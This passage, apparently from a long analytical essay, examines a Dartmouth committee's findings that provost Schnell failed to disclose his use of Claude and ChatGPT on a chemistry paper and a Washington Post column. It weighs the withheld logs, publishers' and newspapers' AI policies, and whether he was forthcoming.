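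Schnell could have deleted ChatGPT conversations before exporting them, so logs that showed only light editing would have supported his account without proving it. But he would have had a hard time explaining a log that showed ChatGPT writing the column from notes.

The committee never interviewed Schnell. According to the report, he did not make himself available at the time it requested and did not propose another. The report mentions only one requested time, and missing it would mean little by itself because provosts are busy. A busy schedule is a less likely explanation for his not suggesting an alternative, since the review concerned his own conduct and the deadline was a few weeks away.

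An interview could have addressed some of the committee's questions that no log would settle, such as why Schnell left a disclosure out, which personal accounts he had and what he meant when he called his use of AI "language refinement". His answers would have been more claims, with no new records to support them. The members could also have asked him about prompts in the Claude logs that seemed to conflict with his emails, and Schnell could have put those prompts in context before Dartmouth published them.

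The committee described all this as "insufficient cooperation", which is fair, because Schnell withheld his personal logs and his answers, and only he could supply them. The charge is milder than obstruction. In setting out the problem, the committee credited him with providing the laptop and did not accuse him of deleting or falsifying anything. Palmer's statement that Schnell "didn't fully cooperate" is about right.

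### What the missing logs can show

Schnell withheld the logs, but that does not prove they would have shown that ChatGPT wrote his column. Courts can sometimes assume that missing evidence would have hurt the side that failed to produce it, which is called an adverse inference. But when someone has lost electronic records that they had a duty to keep, American federal judges may presume that the contents were unfavourable only if that person intended to deprive the other side of them. The Dartmouth committee was not a court, and nobody had ordered Schnell to produce anything.

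The strength of the inference depends on how often a person with harmless logs would also withhold them. Suppose that before the committee asked, the logs seemed equally likely to contradict Schnell's account or to support it. Suppose also that 90 per cent of people whose logs would contradict them would keep them back. If only 10 per cent of people with supportive logs would do the same, then the probability that the withheld logs contradict him is

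0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent.

If half of the people with supportive logs would withhold them, it is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64 per cent.

The percentages used here are made up, but they illustrate that a refusal is weaker evidence when innocent reasons for refusing are more common.

Privacy is one such reason. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) notes that people use ChatGPT for health concerns, legal worries and emotional support as well as for work. A full export would have let Schnell's colleagues read whatever he had typed there. A provost's account might also contain confidential material about staff or budgets, which could embarrass him badly without having anything to do with his column or contradicting what he said about his writing.

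Legal advice could also explain both gaps in Schnell's cooperation. Weeks before the committee met, the Washington Post had described chatbots as holding a "fast-growing trove of intimate data" that opponents in civil litigation can seek, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). Lawyers were also discussing the issue, for example in Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026), an article for a Nevada bar journal. Schnell had attorneys by the end of October. A cautious attorney might well tell a client in his position to hand over nothing voluntarily and to avoid an interview, since he could not control who would see the material or his answers. A lawyer could just as readily give that advice to an innocent client, so following it would not show that he had anything to hide.

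Both explanations are plausible, but there is no evidence that either is correct. When the Associated Press approached Schnell after the report came out, he gave no reason and referred its questions to his attorneys, who did not immediately respond.

Privacy is also a better reason for withholding a whole account than for withholding one conversation. Schnell could have offered only the chats about the Post column and the chemistry paper, or asked a neutral person to pick out the relevant ones. People might have accused him of choosing the flattering parts, but a chat in which he pasted in a full draft and got back a lightly edited version would have been his best defence when students and faculty were calling for his dismissal. Because he didn't produce one, it is somewhat more likely that the logs recorded heavier use of AI than he had described.

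Heavier use, however, could mean that ChatGPT reworded most of his sentences, reorganised his argument or wrote the whole column from an outline. The absence of the logs doesn't show which of these happened, or how many of his other publications he wrote in the same way.

The committee could fairly stop giving Schnell the benefit of the doubt on claims he could have supported but didn't. He said that ChatGPT had refined only "a few arguments" and checked the grammar of the Post column, and after October the committee still had only his word for this. It did not claim to know what was in the logs. It wrote that further information in his possession might have informed its findings, and for the chemistry paper it relied on the Claude logs and emails it had.

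## The chemistry paper: what the Claude logs showed

The committee's finding about the chemistry paper has the most evidence of any it made, because the Claude logs and Schnell's two emails cover the same work.

### The paper and its dates

The article's subtitle is "Reviving the second derivative in chemical kinetics". Chemical kinetics is the study of how fast reactions go. Chemists usually describe a reaction by its rate, the speed at which the concentration of a product rises. If c is the concentration and t is time, the rate is the first derivative,

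v = dc/dt,

and the second derivative is the acceleration, or how fast the rate itself is changing:

a = dv/dt = d²c/dt².

Acceleration can distinguish two reactions that have the same rate at a given moment, when one is speeding up and the other is slowing down. If a substance turns into a product at a rate v proportional to how much of it is left, the acceleration is a = −kv, where k is a positive constant, so the reaction slows down from the start. If instead the product helps to make more of itself, the rate is v = kx(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the material already converted, and the acceleration is a = k(1 − 2x)v. This reaction speeds up until half the material is converted, then slows down.

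Accelerations are hard to measure because small errors in the concentrations become large errors in the second derivative. With the simplest method, which subtracts neighbouring measurements, halving the time between measurements doubles the random error in the rate and quadruples it in the acceleration. A paper about accelerations therefore probably depends on its code and figures as much as its prose. Schnell's paper had a code repository, supplementary materials and at least five figures. One panel of Figure 5 had a line or region labelled "nominal 95%", which usually refers to how often a statistical interval is supposed to contain the true value. If the panel tested whether an estimation method's intervals contained the true value that often, a mistake in the code could have changed the paper's results.

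The journal published the article on 16 September 2026, three weeks after Semafor's test of newspaper columns and five days before the student newspaper reported on Schnell's other writing. The outside scientists who peer-reviewed the article had asked for major revisions, which usually means the journal will accept a paper only after substantial changes.

The committee does not say when Schnell submitted and revised the paper. In one logged request, he told Claude that he was getting ready to submit it to ChemSystemsChem. He probably wrote that in December 2025 or later, after Dartmouth had announced its partnership with Anthropic.

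### What the publisher required

*Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an undated table of publishers' policies, quotes an early version of Wiley's rule. The rule required authors who had used a tool such as ChatGPT "to develop any portion of a manuscript" to describe that use "transparently and in detail" in the Methods or Acknowledgements section. It exempted tools for "spelling, grammar, and general editing". The rule cites a February 2023 position statement on AI by the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, so Wiley must have written this version then or later.

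The rule also gave the journal's editor the final decision on whether a particular use of AI was acceptable. An editor who doesn't know about the AI can't make that decision, so a disclosure is most useful when the author submits the paper, before the reviewers have done their work.

The same table shows that Springer, Taylor & Francis, Elsevier and Sage also required authors to report at least some uses of AI. A few publishers were more specific about the kinds of work Schnell gave to Claude. Oxford University Press required authors to disclose the use of AI to write code or analyse data. Elsevier barred authors from using generative AI to create or alter images, unless the AI was part of the research method. Wiley's early rule mentioned neither code nor figures. A figure is plainly a portion of a manuscript, but an author could argue that code in a separate repository is not.

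According to Schnell, the journal's updated instructions required authors to disclose using AI to develop a paper, and also "for substantive edits or a translation". This wording leaves authors less room to argue that a substantive edit is exempt as routine tidying. The committee reviewed the policies in force at submission, acceptance and publication. It concluded that all of them required disclosure of this kind of AI use, and that Schnell had made no disclosure at submission or publication.

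### Five requests to Claude

According to the committee's report, which Dartmouth published, Schnell used Claude to "substantially edit" the manuscript, fix errors in the code and generate figures. The committee quotes five of his requests as examples. The table applies Wiley's early wording to each request separately, but the committee judged his use of Claude as a whole.

| What Schnell asked Claude to do | Kind of AI use | Did the rule require disclosure? | What the request leaves unproved |
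|---|---|---|---|
| Write a mock referee report on the paper | New text, but for him to read and not for the paper | Probably not, for criticism alone | Whether he changed anything in response |
| Correct the manuscript files and the code, and supply any new figures needed | Rewriting, code and figures, and possibly new text | Yes, unless the corrections were only routine editing | Who worked out the corrections, and how many reached print |
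| Revise Figure 5 by removing a legend and dealing with a badly placed label | Figures | Unclear, since changes of layout may count as editing | Whether Claude had drawn the figure in the first place |
| Look for scientific problems or contradictions | None of the four, since he asked only for a check | Probably not, for a check alone | Whether Claude found any, and what he did about them |
| Compare its version of a response with one by ChatGPT | New text, apparently for the reply to the reviewers | Unclear, since the reply is not part of the manuscript | Which version he sent, and how much he rewrote it |

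The request to correct the files is the most important. Schnell gave Claude the paper's TeX files, from which a typesetting program produces the finished pages. He then wrote, "Please make the corrections to the files, and the repo" (the repository that holds the code). He was asking Claude to change the manuscript itself, rather than asking for advice and making the changes himself.

The quoted request does not make clear which corrections he meant. He may have given Claude a list of exact changes earlier in the conversation, in which case Claude did little more than enter them, or he may have given it the reviewers' criticisms and left it to work out what to write. He also asked Claude to tell him what it had changed so that he could take a look, which fits his public statements that he reviewed his final texts. This also suggests that he had not dictated every change, since if he had,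 he would have known what most of them were.

The quoted requests are weaker evidence about the figures. Schnell wanted the legend removed from Figure 5 because the caption already contained the information, and he pointed out that a label sat on top of a blue line. Neither change would affect a result. He also wrote, "If you have to generate new figures, please provide them to me," but that doesn't establish that Claude generated any. Readers have only the committee's description of logs they can't see as evidence that Claude generated figures or fixed errors in the code, though the request to correct the repository makes the claim about the code easy to believe.

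Schnell told Claude, "I asked ChatGPT to write a version of the response," and asked whether it would now change anything "in your version", so each tool had apparently written one. The committee places this request in the revision stage, when authors normally send the journal a letter answering the reviewers' criticisms one by one. Wiley's rule was about manuscripts and may not have covered such a letter. The reviewers might still have wanted to know about the AI, because they read the letter to learn how the author answers their objections.

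In the same message Schnell wrote, "I made the corrections to the introduction." This is the best evidence in the five requests that he did some of the revising himself. But he had just thanked Claude, so he may have been entering changes it had suggested.

The remaining two requests were for criticism. Schnell asked Claude to write a report on the paper as a reviewer with expertise in nonlinear chemical dynamics. He also asked whether it could find "any scientific issue" that should stop him from submitting. A scientist might ask a colleague for the same help and thank them in the acknowledgements. As Palmer reported, Schnell had told the student newspaper that AI did not "substitute" for his "research, intellectual judgment or authorship", and asking for criticism is compatible with that if he weighed the answers himself. But these requests were for a second opinion on the science and had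 nothing to do with polishing his English.

The committee presents all five requests as part of Schnell's work on the reviewers' comments, but the request for a mock referee report reads as if no real referee had seen the paper. Perhaps he was testing the revised version before sending it back. If he made the request before the first submission, Claude was involved earlier than the committee suggests, and any changes it had made by then needed to be disclosed in the original manuscript.

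### How much reached print

The committee quotes none of Claude's answers, and its account of the paper does not describe comparing them with the published article. Its conclusion that Schnell used AI to "materially alter his published work" implies that some of Claude's output was printed. This is very likely, because once Claude had corrected the source files, it was easiest for Schnell to check and submit them. He could have rejected most of the changes, but then he would have had to redo the revisions by hand.

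The committee gives no figure for how much of the printed article was in Claude's wording, so a reader can't tell whether "substantially" refers to a tenth of the paper or most of it. Someone could estimate the share by comparing the version that the reviewers first saw, the files that Claude returned and the printed article. The committee had the logs, and the journal presumably still has the versions Schnell submitted. If the printed article had 300 sentences, and 45 of them differed from the first version and matched Claude's files word for word, Claude would have supplied the final wording of up to 15 per cent of the article. The true share could be lower, because Schnell might have dictated some of those sentences to Claude.

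The committee's choice of examples also suggests that Claude was more likely revising an existing paper than writing a new one. The committee was trying to show that Schnell had used AI heavily, so it would probably have quoted a request to write a whole section from a few notes if the logs had contained one. The logs can't show how he produced the first draft, which may predate his access to Dartmouth's Claude. He could have written it alone or with ChatGPT.

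This uncertainty matters little to whether he broke the publisher's rule. An author had to disclose AI use in developing "any portion" of a manuscript, so a single figure or a few rewritten paragraphs would be enough. It matters more to how serious the breach was, because failing to disclose AI corrections to three paragraphs misleads readers less than failing to disclose corrections to thirty. The omission would not make the paper's results wrong in either case, and the committee's complaint about the paper concerns disclosure, not its chemistry.

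### Schnell's explanation to the president

Schnell emailed Beilock an explanation on 22 September, the day after the student newspaper's article. He said he had relied on author instructions from before 2025 and had revised the article "without checking the new instructions to the authors", which the publisher had updated to ask for AI disclosures. He also argued that the new instructions required disclosure only from authors who had developed a paper with AI or used it for substantive edits or translation. "This wasn't the case," he wrote, "but a disclosure would have been the best approach."

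He argued both that he didn't know about the requirement and that it didn't apply to what he had done.

The committee found no support for his statement that the publisher began requiring AI disclosures only in 2025. It concluded from the publisher's policies that the requirement went back to at least 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the publisher had an AI rule for nearly the whole time authors could have used it.

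Schnell may still have made an honest mistake. Wiley released AI guidelines for authors at the London Book Fair in March 2025, according to *Wiley Releases AI Guidelines for Authors* (2025), a notice from NISO, a standards body for publishers and libraries. The Publication Plan's *Wiley develops AI guidelines in response to demand from researchers* (2025) explains that the guidelines were for book authors and followed a finding that about 70 per cent of researchers wanted guidance on AI from publishers. Someone who half remembered that announcement could easily conclude that Wiley's AI rules began in 2025. Or Schnell might have last read the journal's instructions in 2022, when they would not have mentioned ChatGPT.

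Either explanation would show why he did not know about the requirement, but neither would excuse him. Authors have to follow the instructions in force when they submit a paper, and he admitted that he had not checked them. The article came out 18 months after the March 2025 announcement, so the requirement was no longer new even by his own dating.

His other defence was that the rule did not cover his use of AI. That would be true only if the corrections Claude made after the reviewers asked for major revisions were minor and Claude produced none of the figures. The committee's description of the logs contradicts him on both points. His case would have been stronger under the old instructions than under the new ones he was paraphrasing, because the old exemption for "general editing" might have covered a good deal of rewording, though not new figures.

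Disclosure would also have been easy and carried little risk for him. Wiley later emphasised in its guidelines for researchers that AI use should not lead to automatic rejection of a manuscript, according to UKSG. Two sentences in the acknowledgements might have been enough: "The author used Claude to revise the text, correct the code and prepare figures after peer review. He checked all the changes and takes responsibility for them." The editor could have asked for more detail, and readers would have known to check the code with some care.

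### The email to the journal

On 6 October, 20 days after the article was published and while the committee's review was under way, Schnell emailed the journal about his use of AI. He mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude. He wrote that he had used ChatGPT for "language refinement" and to improve the exposition, to review the Python code and the documentation that helps other scientists reproduce the results, and to check that the manuscript, supplement and figures were consistent.

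What Schnell told the journal about ChatGPT may be true, since the logs are from a different tool, Claude. He may have used both for similar jobs, as he did with the response to the reviewers. Nobody at Dartmouth could check his description, because he had not given the committee the logs of his personal accounts. But the Claude logs show that his description was incomplete even for ChatGPT, because he had told Claude that ChatGPT wrote a version of the response. That omission is minor if the response was only a letter to the reviewers. Leaving out Claude was a bigger omission, and it bears on his candour as well as on the publisher's rule.

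In the email, Schnell also described a smaller role for the AI than he had requested. He told the journal that an AI had reviewed his code and checked his figures for consistency, but he had asked Claude to correct the code and revise a figure. The difference matters to anyone relying on the paper, because an AI that edits a program, rather than just reporting possible bugs for the author to deal with, can introduce new bugs that the author has to notice.

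Readers don't see an email to the editors. Wiley's early rule called for a description in the paper itself, which a journal can add after publication by attaching a correction. The committee's account of the paper records no reply from the journal to Schnell's email. A correction that repeated his email would credit ChatGPT with the help and omit the tool that had worked on the manuscript files. An accurate correction would have to name both tools and state what each had done to the text, the code and the figures.

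## The Washington Post column: AI use and a newspaper's policy

The committee's second finding, about the Post column, rests on less evidence than its finding about the chemistry paper, but the newspaper's rule was much simpler than the journal's.

### What the column argued

The Post ran the column on 9 August 2026 under the headline "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem." Scapin (2026), a post of the same title on a Montreal college's educational technology blog, reproduced the column's one-sentence summary, which calls for degrees that show separately what graduates can do unaided and what they can do using AI. The column's web address, which may preserve another headline, includes the claim that the fight against cheating does not go "far enough".

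Under this argument, a student can do good work with an LLM as long as an employer looking at the degree can tell that work apart from what the student can do alone. By the same reasoning, a columnist could use ChatGPT if readers knew about it. But the column ran under Schnell's name alone, with no AI disclosure, so readers could not make the distinction he was recommending. That explains why students called him a hypocrite. It doesn't affect whether he broke the Post's rule, which would have applied to a column on any subject.

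### The Post's rule

Albergotti reported that a Post spokesperson told Semafor in August that guest writers must confirm their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". The committee concluded that Schnell had failed to disclose his AI use, in "clear violation" of the newspaper's policy. The committee's method of choosing texts required that the policy be in force when he submitted the column.

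The method also required a record of his AI use. His statement to Semafor that he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check the grammar is enough to meet that requirement.

Wiley's early rule exempted "general editing", so it mattered whether Claude's work on the chemistry paper went further than that. The Post's policy has no such exemption. The committee could therefore believe everything Schnell said about the column and still find that he had broken the policy, which is a good reason to call the violation clear.

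If ChatGPT had only pointed out weak spots and he had fixed them in his own words, he could have argued that no AI had "manipulated" the text he submitted. But he would have needed the chat log to support that defence.

Taken literally, the rule is too broad, and its wording would suit a photograph better than an essay. A spellchecker is editing software, so hardly any guest writer with a word processor could honestly give the confirmation. An editor would presumably not reject a column over a spellchecker, and a writer might reasonably assume that a grammar check was harmless too. It's much harder to assume that about using a chatbot to work on the arguments, because the rule explicitly mentions artificial intelligence.

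"Failed to disclose" also doesn't quite describe the breach. A journal with a disclosure rule lets authors use AI if they report it, but the Post wanted guest writers to confirm that they hadn't used it, so a note at the foot of the column would not have been enough by itself. If Schnell had told the opinion editors about ChatGPT, they could have turned the column down, asked for his original draft or made an exception. If he gave the confirmation, it was untrue by his own later account, although he may not have read the wording closely.

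A later case at another newspaper shows how much Schnell's admission mattered. On 25 November 2026 the New York Times published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, and Pangram classed more than 70 per cent of it as AI-generated. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpert denied using AI and said he was "fully aware" of the paper's ban. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from a detector score and a denial. If Schnell had also denied using AI, the committee, which used no detector, might have had no grounds for examining his column unless it came up in the Claude logs.

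### What Schnell's account leaves open

Schnell told Semafor that he wrote the essay from his "own thinking" and then used ChatGPT. In saying so, he admitted to more than a grammar check. LLM editing matters more in an opinion column than in a chemistry paper, because the paper also offers measurements, while the column has little besides its arguments and their wording.

"Refine" could mean several things. If Schnell's draft had called for more oral exams, ChatGPT might have pointed out that they take a lot of staff time, and Schnell might have worked out a reply himself. It might have reworded his paragraph to make the point more quickly. Or it might have written both the objection and the reply for him to paste in. In the first two cases, he could fairly call the thinking his own. In the third, some of the thinking would be ChatGPT's, even if he agreed with every word.

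His September email to the student newspaper, which The Floating Continent quotes at length, doesn't resolve this. He said the structure was his own work but also that he used AI to improve "organization", which differs little from structure. The email was also about his writing in general, and he had already said that ChatGPT worked on some of the column's arguments.

Schnell added that the column "went through multiple rounds of edits by the Post", so an editor may have written some of the printed sentences. But the rule covers what the writer submits, so the editing is no defence, and it doesn't show that the editors knew ChatGPT had been used. If the editors changed a lot by hand, the printed version's detector score of 100 per cent is even harder to reconcile with light use of AI.

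The missing personal logs matter more for the column than for the chemistry paper because ChatGPT was the only tool Schnell named for the column. For the paper, the committee could compare his emails with his requests to Claude and see that he had left things out, but it had no ChatGPT log to check his account of the column against. The Post should still have the version he submitted and its editors' changes, but those wouldn't show how he had produced the column.

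Some news coverage overstated the evidence. The Associated Press story on ABC News stated that the column "was found to be entirely written by AI", but that was Semafor's detector result, not a finding by the committee. The breach is well established by Schnell's own account, but it is unclear how much of the column AI wrote.

### The Post's response

When Semafor asked about the flagged columns, the Post's spokesperson pointed to the policy and did not comment on any of them. Of the 50 columns Pangram had labelled as partly or wholly AI-generated, 17 were in the Post, including Schnell's, and 12 were in the Times, which leaves 21 for the Journal. Some of the "partly" labels may be wrong, and Semafor's article doesn't give the number of columns it tested from each paper, so these counts can't be used to compare the three. But if most of the Post's 17 flags were correct, Schnell was far from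 the only guest writer to break its rule that month.

The Financial Times handled a similar case more openly. Earlier in August, readers questioned whether AI had written one of its guest columns. The newspaper, which bars AI from the writing process, conceded that AI had been used to shorten the column and added a note to it.

The Post was open to some uses of AI in opinion writing. In 2025 it planned to let nonprofessional writers submit columns with help from an AI tool called Ember. According to GovTech's *The Washington Post will let amateur writers submit opinion columns*, the plan included a story-strength tracker, a sidebar for parts such as the "early thesis" and "supporting points", and an assistant that would ask the writer "developmental questions". An assistant that asks questions can leave all the writing to the author, so the plan is compatible with a ban on AI-made text. It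 fits less well with a ban on submissions "manipulated" with AI, because a good question can change an argument as much as a rewritten paragraph can.

### What other newspapers allow

The Wall Street Journal would probably have accepted Schnell's column even if he had disclosed his use of ChatGPT. On 24 August it published the piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that prompted Semafor's test. That piece also scored 100 per cent on Pangram, and Druckenmiller confirmed that he used AI to write everything, comparing it to using a calculator for maths.

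The Journal's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, called AI a "fact of modern life". He said the test was whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author had the standing and credibility to make it. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026), a news story in the Post, noted that the Journal added no disclosure even after Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described this as permission for opinion authors to use AI without disclosing it. Schnell said the argument of his column was his own, and a university provost has the standing to write about cheating at universities.

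Many journalists, including some at the Journal, disliked the paper's position. LoGiurato (2026) reports in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that the Journal's newsroom staff and union raised concerns about the precedent. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Nover that using AI to write an entire piece went against current norms, and that the Journal should at least have disclosed it.

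Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which reports on the news industry, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would do the same as the Journal. None of those who replied said yes, according to the summary *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The site discloses that an AI drafted the summary and human editors revised it. The summary doesn't give the number of replies, and editors who quietly accept AI-written columns had a reason not to answer.

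The editors who replied all rejected AI-written columns but disagreed on how much AI help a writer could have. The table shows how the positions reported by Albergotti, Nover and Abu-Fadel apply to the two things Schnell said he had done.

| Newspaper | Position on AI in guest columns | Grammar check | Refining a few arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | Writers confirm that they did not use AI or editing software to create or manipulate the text | Barred, if taken literally | Barred |
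| USA Today | Nothing beyond basic spelling and grammar checks | Allowed | Barred |
| New York Times | No AI in "developing and drafting" essays | Probably allowed | Probably barred |
| Financial Times | No AI in the writing process | Unclear | Probably barred |
| Chicago Tribune | Opinions "crafted and honed by humans" | Unclear | Probably barred |
| Los Angeles Times | AI for research and reporting, but no generated text | Probably allowed | Depends on whether he used ChatGPT's wording |
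| The Oregonian | The editor finds a ban on polishing hard to justify, but rejects AI-generated arguments and drafts | Probably allowed | Depends on whether ChatGPT supplied any of the argument |
| Wall Street Journal | The argument must be the author's own, with no disclosure required | Allowed | Allowed |

Most of these papers, not just the Post, would probably have objected to what Schnell described, but they had no common standard. His use of AI would have complied with the Journal's policy. Whether it complied at the Los Angeles Times or The Oregonian would have depended on details that only his drafts or ChatGPT logs could supply. The committee did not need those records because the Post's rule was so strict.

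Smaller papers often had no public rule. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers, some of whom work for Pangram's maker, checked 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed any use of AI and only seven of the newspapers had a public AI policy. A regular newspaper reader could get the impression that nobody expects disclosure. That might explain why a guest writer didn't think to mention ChatGPT, but not why he would overlook a confirmation that the Post required.

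### Ghostwriters

Newspapers have long published ghostwritten columns. Helen Jung of The Oregonian hesitated over a ban on AI polishing because papers already run pieces that communications staff write or heavily edit for executives and officials. The podcast host Joe Weisenthal, whom Nover quotes, was more permissive. He argued that if few people minded when an underling wrote the column, the only lasting question is whether the writing is any good.

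Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, would also treat ghostwriters and AI alike, but by requiring disclosure of both. Kennedy accepts that disclosure would weaken the author's argument in readers' eyes, and thinks it should if the author couldn't be bothered to write the piece.

The Post's rule, as its spokesperson quoted it, covers only AI and software. Schnell would not have broken it if someone in Dartmouth's communications office had written the whole column from his notes without using either, though he might then have written less of the column himself than he did with ChatGPT.

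## Whether he was forthcoming, and whether he met Dartmouth's standards

The Washington Post and the chemistry journal had written rules on AI, so the committee could compare Schnell's conduct with those rules. The members had to rely more on their own judgement to answer President Beilock's last two questions, which were whether Schnell had been honest about his AI use and whether that use would violate Dartmouth policy.

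### "Honest" and "forthcoming"

Beilock had asked whether Schnell was honest. In the summary of the report that Dartmouth published, the committee answered that he "was not forthcoming about his AI use". That is a different and milder criticism than calling him dishonest, because a person can answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing.

To call him dishonest, the committee would have had to show that he knew a statement was untrue or meant it to mislead. The Claude logs and the emails record what he asked for and what he told people, but not what he believed at the time.

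A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. An incomplete statement can be true and still mislead someone who takes it for the whole story. Not answering leaves people uninformed but doesn't misinform them. The table applies these distinctions to what Schnell told people between August and October.

| Whom he told | His account | What the records showed | False, incomplete or silent? |
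|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor, August | ChatGPT refined a few arguments in the Post column and checked its grammar | Nothing either way, without the ChatGPT log | Unknown |
| The Dartmouth, 18 September | AI helped with language, clarity, organisation and efficiency | Claude had also worked on the code and figures of a paper published two days earlier | Incomplete, if he meant all his work |
| The Dartmouth, in a follow-up | He drafted that email himself and an AI reworded parts of it | Nothing either way, without the draft or the log | Unknown, and he explained only when asked |
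| Beilock, 22 September | He had not used AI for substantive edits to the chemistry paper, and the publisher's rule was new | Claude had edited the paper substantially, and the rule dated from 2023 or earlier | False on both points, knowingly or not |
| The journal, 6 October | ChatGPT helped with the paper's language, code review and consistency checks | Claude had worked on the paper too | Incomplete |
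| The committee | He provided no personal logs and did not meet the members | Not applicable | Silent |

The email to Beilock is the most serious of these, because he was answering to the person who had appointed him and he denied what the logs later showed. The word "substantive" gives him a possible defence. A scientist might think of the equations and results as the substance of a paper, and everything else as presentation. On that reading, Claude could have reworded half the introduction without making a substantive edit. Corrections to the code are harder to defend this way, since the code may have produced the results.

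He could presumably also have checked his conversations with Claude before he wrote to the president. The committee was able to read his requests, so he had evidently not deleted them. I think carelessness is still a possible explanation, but it would mean that he denied something to the president without taking a few minutes to look it up. The wrong date for the publisher's rule is easier to explain by a bad memory.

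His email to the journal left out a second tool. An AI disclosure is supposed to be complete, and the editors had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. This is a different problem from his quotation in the student newspaper, because the reporters were asking about his writing, not his code, and readers wouldn't expect a quotation to list every tool he had used.

Schnell named ChatGPT but left out Claude. He may have forgotten, or thought of the two tools as interchangeable. Deliberate concealment makes little sense, even though he named the tool whose logs he controlled and omitted the one whose logs Dartmouth could read. The omitted tool was the one most likely to come to light, and he had already accepted most of the embarrassment by admitting to ChatGPT. Still, he was supplying a missing disclosure during an investigation into missing disclosures, and what he supplied was incomplete.

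Some of what he said is consistent with the committee's evidence. He told the student newspaper that he regarded LLMs as "assistive tools" that do not "identify the problem" or "design the research project", according to Palmer. None of the five requests to Claude that the committee quotes was for either task. In Crisis Magazine's *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic* (2026), Anne Hendershott went further and argued that nothing in the public record suggests AI supplied his expertise, findings or judgement. She compared his use of AI to her own copy editor's work, which had included revising some of her sentences and catching wrong dates and percentages.

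The comparison is reasonable for much of what Schnell asked Claude to do, although copy editors rarely fix a scientist's code. But the committee objected that Schnell had not told people about the help, and the comparison doesn't address that. Hendershott and her editor used tracked changes, so they have a record of who changed what. Schnell produced no such record for the Post column.

In ordinary English, someone can be "not forthcoming" by staying silent, as he did with the committee, or by making incomplete statements, even if they are true. If the finding rested only on his silence, it would be weak, because he may have been following a lawyer's advice. It would also add little to the committee's separate complaint about "insufficient cooperation". But the finding is sound on the two emails about the chemistry paper alone, in which he described to the president and the journal a smaller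 role for the AI than the logs support. A claim that he lied would need evidence of what he knew. The strongest candidate for a lie is his denial to Beilock, and whether it was one depends on how he understood one adjective.

### The three Dartmouth policies

The committee found that Schnell "fell short of the standards" in the Code of Ethical Conduct, the Academic Honor Principle and a professionalism policy at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine. Judging by their titles, none of these is an AI policy, and the committee's summary cites their general standards but no clause on AI.

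The Academic Honor Principle applies to everyone at the university, including the provost. Dartmouth's *Academic Honor Policy for Undergraduate Students in the Arts and Sciences* quotes it as making "faculty, staff, and students" responsible for a culture of "integrity, honesty, and respect in teaching, learning, scholarship, and creative work". A chemistry article is plainly scholarship, but a newspaper column is less clearly covered unless it counts as creative work.

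That sentence can apply to AI use without mentioning it. An author who breaks a journal's disclosure rule and then gives the editors an incomplete account has a problem with honesty in scholarship, whether the undisclosed help came from an LLM, a statistician or a paid ghostwriter.

The committee's chair, Kotz, had also connected the principle with AI. As provost, he told students on 30 August 2023 that the misuse of generative AI "to cheat or plagiarize" violated it. Schnell's case differs somewhat, because nobody was grading the chemistry paper and the committee does not accuse him of plagiarism in its summary. The relevant part of the principle is therefore its broad requirement of honesty, not the prohibition on cheating that students usually associate with it.

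Judging by its name, the Code of Ethical Conduct covers more than scholarship, and the committee treated it as binding on the provost. Such codes usually require employees to be truthful and to follow the rules that apply to their work. Under a requirement like that, Schnell's email to Beilock would matter at least as much as anything he asked Claude to do, because in it he was explaining himself to his superior. The Post column would also be relevant, because he disregarded the newspaper's conditions while writing about running a university.

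The Geisel policy's full title is "Policy on Expectations for Professionalism for Faculty, Non-Faculty Academics, and Staff", so it covers people who work at the medical school. The committee presumably regarded Schnell as one of them, which is plausible for a mathematical biologist who studies enzymes. Professionalism normally includes taking responsibility for one's work and dealing openly with colleagues. By that measure, not checking a journal's current instructions would be a small lapse, and not offering the committee another time to meet might be a larger one.

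The committee answered a slightly different question from the one it received. Beilock asked whether Schnell's *AI use* would violate Dartmouth policy, but the committee says it considered his *conduct* in light of the three policies. His conduct also includes what he told people afterwards, so he could have fallen short of a policy mainly through his emails, with the AI editing playing a small part. The summary lists the three policies together and does not match each one to a particular act.

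### Falling short of a standard and violating a rule

The committee described a "violation" of the journal's requirement and a "clear violation" of the newspaper's policy, but it wrote that Schnell "fell short" of Dartmouth's own policies.

People either follow a rule such as "describe any AI use in the acknowledgements" or break it, but they can meet a standard such as maintaining a culture of honesty to different degrees. A professor who forgets to thank a colleague for a useful idea falls a little short of that standard, and one who invents data falls very far short. A reader who is told only that someone fell short knows that the person should have done better, but not how much better.

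The committee was not following the policies' complaint procedures, so it did not find him guilty of violating any of the policies. The procedure in Dartmouth's honour policy would not have applied to him anyway, because that policy covers only undergraduates and special students who are not seeking a degree. The Academic Honor Principle itself does bind a provost, but Dartmouth would have needed a different procedure to find that Schnell had broken it.

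News reports tended to be imprecise about this. Palmer wrote that Schnell "fell short" of the university's "academic integrity standards". The verb is the committee's, but "academic integrity standards" describes only one of the three policies well. It would be wrong to go further and report that Dartmouth found him guilty of academic misconduct.

### Did Dartmouth have a rule for its faculty?

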